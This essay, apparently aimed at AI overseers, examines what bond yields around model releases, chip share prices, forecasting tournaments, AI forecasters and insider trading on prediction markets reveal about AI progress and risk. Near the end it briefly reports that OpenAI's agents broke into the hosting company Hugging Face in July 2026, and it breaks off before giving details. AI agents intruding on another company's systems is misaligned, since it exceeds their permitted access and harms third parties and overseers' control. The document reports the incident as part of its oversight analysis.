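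At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated how much higher it should have been if investors had believed various forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They assumed that such AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year.

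| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little weight on transformative AI arriving within ten years. They estimated that if investors had misjudged interest rates by three percentage points, bets against government bonds could be worth $1 trillion in total, and they doubted that professional traders would overlook so much money. The gap between forecasts and rates persisted as AI improved. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a Mercatus Center interview from March 2026, Halperin discusses why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

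There is some evidence for the link between growth and interest rates that the argument depends on. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. In an interview that the economist Scott Sumner quotes, Halperin puts the relationship at roughly one for one. The evidence on extinction is much thinner. Chow and colleagues rely on cases such as Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. No country in the data was close to 30% growth or extinction, so the forecasts in the table extrapolate a long way.

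Low rates are also weak evidence if investors have never considered transformative AI. One reader of the essay argued that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all", and that a price cannot reveal a belief nobody holds. Others replied that AI had already received too much attention for traders to have ignored it, and this argument has become stronger since 2023. But an investor can believe in transformative AI and still have little reason to bet on it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI caused extinction overnight, the bet would never pay off because other investors would have no chance to change their minds.

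Growth might also fail to reduce the value of saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI led to new products that even rich people badly wanted, such as a treatment that slowed ageing, extra money would remain valuable and people would keep saving.

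Other forces move interest rates too. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that more government borrowing to pay for Social Security could raise the long-run real rate by about half a percentage point, and that deglobalisation could do the same. According to the table, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise rates by the same amount. An overseer who saw a half-point rise could not tell from the rise alone whether it came from expectations about AI, government borrowing or deglobalisation.

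### Bond yields around model releases

One way to separate the effect of AI on bond prices from that of pensions is to check how bond prices move when AI news arrives. Economists call this an *event study*, a test of whether prices moved unusually around the dates of a chosen kind of news. Bond prices are usually expressed as a *yield*, the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the borrower repays. When the price rises, the yield falls.

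*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds (Treasuries). Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025.

Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, whereas they should have risen if the releases made investors expect rapid growth or extinction. The average decline exceeded ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

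Many other things happened in those weeks, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether random dates would show similar falls. For a *permutation test*, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured yields around each set. For a *time-shift test*, they kept the release dates but moved the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for one company hurrying out a model in response to another's. But it needs a long run of data after each release, so they left out releases after early July 2025.

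They also divided the releases into good and bad news about the speed of AI progress, using a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines users' predictions. They counted a release as good news, meaning only that progress looked faster, if the median date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release, and as bad news if the date moved later.

Each *p-value* in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Andrews and Farboodi raised these values to account for testing many kinds of bond at once.

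| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days either side | Permutation test, 30 days either side | Time-shift test, 15 days either side | Time-shift test, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter period, and weak for all releases over the longer one. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also compared the size of the changes. They ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. For 20-year Treasuries, the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, was 0.59 over the shorter period but only 0.17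 over the longer one.

A few unusual releases could distort a sample this small. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shook the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they removed any single date, but removing certain sets of two or three made the falls statistically insignificant. The falls after good news remained at longer maturities when the researchers adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

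### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

According to the formula, a fall in real yields should mean lower expected growth, a lower risk of extinction, or more uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, covered model releases from five companies in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average. It concluded that new models "may have fueled pessimism" about the direction of AI's effects on growth. It could not distinguish a lower chance of extinction from a lower chance of unlimited abundance, because money would be useless in either case and bond prices would respond identically.

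That version also found, unexpectedly, that yields moved no further around releases than at other times, but moved down more consistently. If releases had brought unusually important news, some good and some bad, yields should have moved further in both directions.

Readers drew different conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". But if investors gave transformative AI no chance, a new chatbot should not affect the price of a 30-year government bond. An article from MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, reported that yields fell most when Metaculus forecasters became more optimistic about AI progress.

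The pessimistic reading is hard to reconcile with the size of the fall in interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered real interest rates on money lent more than ten years ahead by 0.098 percentage points. If σ is 2 and the whole fall comes from growth, investors must have lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by half of that, 0.049 points. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.47 points, so investors who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5%. If the whole fall came from extreme outcomes, investors must have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 2.93 points in total.

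Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these figures may seem surprisingly large, and in the 2026 version they no longer favour the pessimistic reading. Evidence from technology companies' capital spending points the opposite way. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this spending to estimate expected growth, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise as high but with a lot of uncertainty.

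General uncertainty about growth does not seem to explain the falls either. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, uncertainty builds up over time, so it should lower rates more for longer-term loans. They found almost no such pattern.

Several economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth. Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone shares the gains. AI makes people who own shares richer, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds may become poorer. The second group then wants to save more, which pushes down the interest rate on safe bonds. In Maresca's main calculation, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

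Maresca had earlier published a model in which AI could push rates up to 16%. The newsletter Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If rates could be either very high or very low when transformative AI is close, low rates are weak evidence that AI is progressing slowly.

Caballero's explanation also starts with inequality, but does not require anyone to become poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI raises share prices, their wealth grows, and they put some of their extra savings into government bonds.

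Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make it easier for the United States to repay its debt, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi partly tested this idea using credit default swaps, which insure investors against a US government default. If AI made the debt safer, this insurance should have become cheaper around AI model releases, but they found no clear pattern.

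The bond investor PIMCO suggests a simpler version of the savings argument, in which people who fear losing their jobs to AI save more as a precaution. PIMCO therefore thinks AI could lower interest rates in the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run. This argument is compatible with Andrews and Farboodi's result on uncertainty, because they tested uncertainty about the whole economy, and a worker can be confident about national growth while worrying about her own wages.

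None of these explanations clearly accounts for why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not really bad. Around the bad-news releases, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news releases.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, to a sample that had consisted mostly of closed ones. Long-term yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones, which is hard to explain if investors care only about how fast AI is improving. They may expect closed models to concentrate profits among shareholders and open models to spread the gains, which would fit the explanations based on inequality. Björkegren concludes more cautiously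 that yields may respond to factors such as licensing as well as to technical progress.

The opposite movements also limit what an overseer could learn by adding up the effects of closed releases. Björkegren suggests that AI releases may have a smaller overall effect on yields than the closed models imply.

### Share prices

Share prices might seem a more natural place to look, since AI companies' profits depend directly on AI. Chow and colleagues advise against it. A share is worth the company's future profits, discounted because investors prefer money now to money later. If a company pays out the same profit every year, its share price is:

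price = yearly profit per share ÷ discount rate

Transformative AI could raise both parts of this fraction. Suppose a company earns $10 a share and the discount rate is 5%, so each share is worth $200. If investors come to expect AI to double profits to $20 but also to raise the discount rate to 12%, the value of each share falls to $167. Someone who saw only the price might wrongly conclude that investors had become less hopeful about AI.

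Share prices also leave out some of the most important companies and outcomes. When Chow and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so even if investors had expected it to build transformative AI within a year, it had no public share price to reflect that. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would reduce this problem for one developer. But even publicly traded shares might not reflect expectations of transformative AI, because a government might seize the profits of the company that built it, and shares would be worthless if AI caused extinction. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper still finds a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the extra return that investors demand for holding shares.

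Even apparently clear news can have little effect on share prices. One reader of Chow and colleagues' advice observed that Microsoft's shares rose only about 1% when it announced a large investment in OpenAI. This might mean that investors thought the investment would earn little, or that most of them already knew about it.

Another reader, who had recommended watching chip companies, replied that an overseer should compare their shares with other shares. This comparison removes much of the problem with discount rates. Suppose a chip company and an ordinary company both earn $10 a share, and investors then expect AI to raise those earnings to $40 and $20. If the discount rate also rises from 5% to 12%, the chip share rises from $200 to $333 and the ordinary share falls from $200 to $167. The chip share is now worth twice as much as the ordinary share, and would be at any discount rate that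 applied to both.

Comparing a chipmaker's share price with another company's helps show how much investors expect chipmakers to earn. Sales figures show how many chips customers have bought so far, and relative share prices add investors' estimates of future demand. But the comparison cannot reveal expectations of extinction, which would wipe out both companies, and it works less well if the chipmaker's profits lie further in the future than the other company's. It also did not help with the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study, because neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed a clear pattern around them.

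### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

The heavy selling of AI shares in autumn 2026 is a test of what share prices show about AI. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Chipmakers' shares fell further, with the PHLX index of chip shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

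AI was improving quickly at the same time. Four days after the November fall, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that the model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, beating the previous record of 169.

Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They also wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. An overseer who looked only at the fall in share prices might have mistaken these worries for a loss of faith in AI's abilities. A limit on data centres would reduce chip sales however capable the models were. Low returns on AI spending are closer to a judgement about AI itself, but even they could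 occur because competition passes most of the benefit to customers rather than shareholders.

Comparing chip shares with other shares does not solve this problem. If the Nasdaq was down about 12% and chip shares about 25%, chip shares had lost roughly 15% of their value relative to the index. This figure is rough because the dates do not match exactly and the Nasdaq includes chip companies. The relative fall suggests that investors had become less confident about chipmakers' profits in particular, as one would expect if they feared that fewer data centres would be built.

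The fall should therefore barely change an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer starts with a 10% probability that progress has slowed sharply, and that a fall this large has a 30% chance if progress has slowed and a 20% chance if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the fall raises the probability to about 14%. If the new benchmark record is one-fifth as likely when progress has slowed as when it hasn't, it then lowers the probability to about 3%. The record is better evidence because it measures capability directly.

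### Which questions these prices can answer

The fall was more informative about whether AI companies could keep raising money. The largest technology companies increasingly depended on lenders and shareholders to fund their plans. If their share prices fall and their borrowing costs rise, they may have to delay data centres. An agency that forecasts computing capacity should then lower its estimates, even if it does not know exactly why investors are worried.

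Long-term interest rates are better for detecting a very large change in investors' expectations than for ruling one out. Current rates are compatible with investors ignoring AI, expecting slow progress, or, as in Maresca's model, expecting rapid growth but still wanting safe bonds. But if the real rate rose to 8%, the pension costs and trade disruption that Rachel considers would explain only about one percentage point of the increase. An overseer would then have good reason to investigate whether investors had begun to expect something extraordinary from AI, although the rate would not show whether they were hopeful or afraid.

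Bond yields are of little use for judging a single new model. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases over three years to find an average effect of about a tenth of a percentage point, and news about inflation or a failing bank could easily hide that effect in any one month. Treasury yields also reflect the whole economy, so they cannot be used to tell which developer has a dangerous model or whether its safeguards work. A company's share price might fall after a serious accident, but only once investors had heard about it, and an overseer would want to know sooner.

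## How well do markets and forecasters predict AI, and should insiders trade?

An overseer can ask a forecasting panel about one company's model or one kind of accident, which is impossible with the bond market. The answer is useful only if forecasters are good at predicting AI, and enough questions have now resolved to check whether they are.

### Forecasts that have settled

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Four of them were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge (MMLU, a 57-subject exam) and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on the actual result.

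| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved, so one misjudgement could have caused every error, and the true ratio is much lower.

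The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the formula. Extending a trend costs almost nothing, so an overseer who pays for a panel should check that it does better.

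The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has also underestimated AI so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares its forecasts with events. Most forecasters expected AI agents to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but agents reached that mark in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

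Todd, who sits on the panel, was more optimistic than most of its members but still guessed too low. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. His review covers only a handful of questions that he selected, so it cannot establish the panel's overall accuracy. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

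People who already believed in rapid progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
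| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The cybersecurity error matters most to an overseer. Some respondents overestimated how likely developers were to hide high Cybench scores, which might attract regulators' attention. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year, which it did. A similar question about AI's power to persuade people could not be resolved, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks.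 A company can therefore unintentionally void a forecasting question that depends on its own risk ratings.

### Why the errors mostly ran one way

Todd says his own forecasts were low because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. He guessed something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise over time. Scores on hard benchmarks tend to grow exponentially before they level off near 100%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points expects 6% after another six months and 8% after a year, while one who thinks in multiples expects 8% and then 16%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

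Some well-known AI forecasts have been too fast, so moving every forecast earlier by a fixed amount would make those less accurate. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. At that pace, something the scenario expected to take 12 months takes 16. The errors also varied by subject. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's figure, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

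Even an accurate benchmark forecast can mislead an overseer who wants to know how much real work AI does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from software benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. The projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's systems did. Real research tasks are messier than test questions. Forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise too slowly, but people who treated those scores as a measure of automated research may have expected too much.

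### Questions that take decades

Most of these questions settled within three years, and anyone could look up the answers. The questions that matter for long-term policy, such as when AI will match people at all work or whether it will cause a catastrophe, have neither advantage. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament settles in 2030.

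Overseers cannot yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with the risks they predicted by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters included people who thought the danger was high and people who thought it was negligible. A stronger link might appear once more questions settle.

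Disputed definitions also make AI forecasts hard to interpret. One tournament asked forecasters whether artificial general intelligence would exist by 2030. Because people disagree about what the term means, the organisers made the answer depend on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that it exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, but those figures are partly forecasts of Bostrom's opinion. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing the same definition can move the median date by 10 to 15 years.

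Long-range estimates have also moved a great deal. The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five. If forecasters weigh evidence well, news should, on average, move their estimates forward about as much as back. Large moves in one direction suggest that the original estimates gave too little weight to fast progress. Betting might correct such errors, but contracts that last for decades tie up traders' money and so attract few traders.

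AI solved a major open mathematical problem much sooner than forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof described in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

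Forecasters who focus on AI have done better on technical questions than on how people respond to AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the world up to 2026. Most of the essay's technical predictions came true, including that chatbots would become agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. An overseer deciding whether a law will work depends heavily on predictions about how people will respond.

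### AI systems as forecasters

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first win for an AI, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). This was a rapid improvement. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, reports that one of the site's own AI systems, a fairly simple one, came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring contest. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

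Results in a single contest reflect luck as well as skill, so Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI systems (bots). The organisers choose the bots by their results on other questions and hide the professionals' answers from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. In the table, zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

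| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that equally skilled teams would show a gap at least as large as the summer one by chance about 94% of the time. The best individual people still have an edge, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

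Earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters often relied on questions that had already been settled, so a model may have seen the answers in its training data or on a web page with the wrong date. Metaculus and ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both avoid this by asking about the future. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters. The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

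Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, which argues that AI systems rely on market prices and change their forecasts whenever the market moves, even when the news does not justify it. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it cites the professionals' large leads in Metaculus's earlier seasons, though those leads had almost vanished by 2026. But *The copier line*, an independent online analysis, supports the point about prices. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An overseer who copied the price on those questions would have done at least as well as nearly every system.

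Cheap AI forecasts could change the most on questions that have no market price to copy, which include most questions about AI oversight. The better systems in one Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. At that price, an agency could ask 200 questions every week for a year for about $14,600, or what it would take to pay seven members of LEAP. It could ask about each large developer separately, repeat the questions after every model release, and send an investigator when a probability jumped. If it ran the forecasting system on its own secure computers, it could also add confidential incident reports to the background material. A public market could not use those reports without revealing something about them.

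AI forecasters have serious weaknesses for this use. They underestimated AI progress along with the humans, as the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem shows. Several leading systems also run on models made by the companies an agency oversees. For example, Metaculus says the winner of its spring tournament used OpenAI's GPT-5 for part of its research. An agency could compare models from several developers, but their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had learned from the same material. Typical questions in that tournament, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, settled within a few months, so good results there do not establish that the same systems can estimate the chance of a rare accident.

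No forecaster, human or machine, can use a fact known only inside a company unless someone reveals it. Advocates of markets hope employees will do so by trading.

### The OpenAI dismissal and the suspicious wallets

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the report. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo had told staff about the firing earlier that year. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders do not know what the employee bet on or how much money was involved.

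WIRED also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records every trade on a public ledger under a digital wallet number rather than a name. Unusual Whales looked for trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023 that came from new accounts, involved large sums or were otherwise unusual. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades.

In the most striking group, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

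These are suspicions, and nobody has publicly linked any of the 77 positions to an OpenAI employee. A new account with one successful bet is weak evidence. Suppose 1,000 new accounts each place a large bet at 30 cents, and each bet has a 30% chance of winning, as the price implies. About 300 will win by luck, and anyone who looks only at the winners will see 300 new accounts with perfect records. Luck is a much poorer explanation for 13 new wallets making the same correct bet within two days. But one person could own all 13, and that person could have heard a rumour, seen a leak or copied somebody else's trade. The dismissal shows that at least one employee misused confidential information, and the wallet analysis suggests that an unknown number of other people may have done so.

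### Did the trades reveal anything about risk?

The trades that Unusual Whales flagged concerned Altman's job and the launch dates of products such as the browser, GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The trades on Altman's job were at least relevant to who controlled the company. An attentive regulator could have learned from the other trades only that a product was coming, in the browser's case less than two days before everyone else found out. None of the reported trades concerned a dangerous capability, a failed safety test or an accident.

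One reason is that people can only trade on the contracts an exchange offers, and contracts on launch dates are popular. An employee who knew about the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face before the public did could not have revealed it by betting on the next model's release date. She would have needed a contract on that kind of incident and enough people betting against her to make the bet worthwhile.

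Timing also limits what an overseer can learn. An insider who expects an announcement on Thursday does best to buy on Tuesday or Wednesday, because her money is tied up for only a day or two and the plan is unlikely to change. A regulator would usually want months of warning. An employee might bet earlier on a safety problem if she thought the company would eventually have to disclose it, but if the company could keep it secret, the contract might never pay out.

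The trades so far are therefore poor evidence for or against the idea that markets could expose risks. They show that some people will bet on secrets they know, as the idea requires, but they did not involve the secrets that matter to overseers.

### The arguments for and against insider trading

Supporters of insider trading think an accurate price is valuable no matter who supplies the information. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios in 2025 that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* also quotes him calling it "a good thing" for people to have an edge. An employee who is afraid of her manager might never send a memo to a regulator, but she can trade from a wallet without her name on it. If her company has been telling the public that a model is safe,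 her bet against that claim could move the price without her revealing any documents.

An employee who trades on inside information usually breaks a promise to her employer. Companies need to discuss unfinished test results frankly, and managers who suspected colleagues of betting on those results might share them with fewer people. This could leave the company's own safety staff less informed. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities, but that protection doesn't cover placing a bet.

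Insiders can also drive away other traders. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1, one trader in five already knows the outcome, and the others buy or sell at random. If the contract is going to pay, 60% of traders will want to buy (the 20% who know and half of the other 80%). If it isn't, only 40% will. So when someone wants to buy, the chance that the contract will pay is 60%, and anyone who sells to them for less than 60 cents will lose money on average. By the same reasoning, anyone who pays more than 40 cents to someone who wants to sell will also lose money on average. A researcher with good reason to believe the chance is 55% will therefore neither buy at 60 cents nor sell at 40. If half the traders were insiders, the prices would be 75 and 25 cents.

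The price then depends more on a few people with inside information and less on the scattered hunches that markets are supposed to combine. This might be a good trade-off when a few employees already know the answer, such as whether a model has failed a test, but it would be a bad one when nobody can know the answer yet, such as how many accidents will happen next year. A sponsor's automated market maker would keep the market trading, but insiders would still collect much of the money meant for honest research.

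Leaks can also do harm. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes research by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit, into wallets that made large bets on unlikely events. The group found 152 wallets that had bet on military matters, won 97% of the time on average and made $8 million in total. Every bet was at odds of 35% or less, so wallets chosen without regard to their results should have won about a third of the time at most. The success rate is less remarkable than it looks, because a search for accounts that made large profits will find mostly winners. One of these wallets bet on American military action hours before the United States bombed Iran, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

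Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the same public ledger. In AI, a sudden bet that a developer will announce a security breach could alert criminals to a weakness the company has not yet fixed. An overseer would much prefer to receive that warning privately.

The most troubling objection is that a bet can reward a bad outcome. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if an AI company has a serious accident cost 20 cents. An engineer who spends $10,000 on them makes a profit of $40,000 if the accident happens. She has a reason to ignore a fault she could fix, or to delay telling her managers about an accident that has already happened until she has finished buying. The risk is smaller if the stakes are low compared with her salary and shares, but the sums in the browser trades were not low.

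### American rules and the exchanges' policies

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates event contracts on American exchanges. Its Rule 180.1 bans fraud, including trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Under this rule, traders may use private information if they don't deceive anyone or breach a duty, so a farmer may trade wheat futures based on what she knows about her own harvest. But an OpenAI employee who bets on a secret launch against company policy could be breaking the law as well as risking her job. A separate provision bars federal employees from trading on non-public government information, which would apply to staff at a federal body that tests AI models.

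Prosecutors have begun bringing criminal cases over prediction-market bets. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that an American special forces soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, pleaded not guilty to charges over bets on the raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In May, prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for. The employee had not entered a plea at the time of the report. Members of Congress were threatening stricter rules, while the exchanges argued that they could police themselves.

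Kalshi bans insider trading. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Its staff compare traders' names with employment records, social media and political campaign payrolls. They could also search for the names of AI company employees, although this would miss a friend who trades on an employee's behalf.

Polymarket used to be more welcoming to insiders in its public statements, as Coplan's remarks suggest, and its wallets make traders harder to identify. Gizmodo describes a wider crackdown on insider trading in early 2026 and suggests a commercial motive, since exchanges that want corporate partners cannot easily invite those companies' employees to trade on confidential information. OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets".

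Together, these rules mean that a regulator cannot simply watch a public market and wait for laboratory staff to trade. A legislature that wanted employees' knowledge could instead require large developers to let some employees answer a regulator's questions in confidence, and could pay those employees under a proper scoring rule. They would not be breaking a duty, because they would have permission to take part, and their answers would not appear on a public ledger. The payments would have to be small enough that nobody could gain much by letting an accident happen.

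## Do compulsory reports capture what matters?

Employees who know about a safety problem can rarely trade on it legally, so overseers depend heavily on what companies must report. In July 2026, half a year after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. California had an office and an online portal to receive reports of serious accidents, but news of the break-in came out through other channels.

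### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

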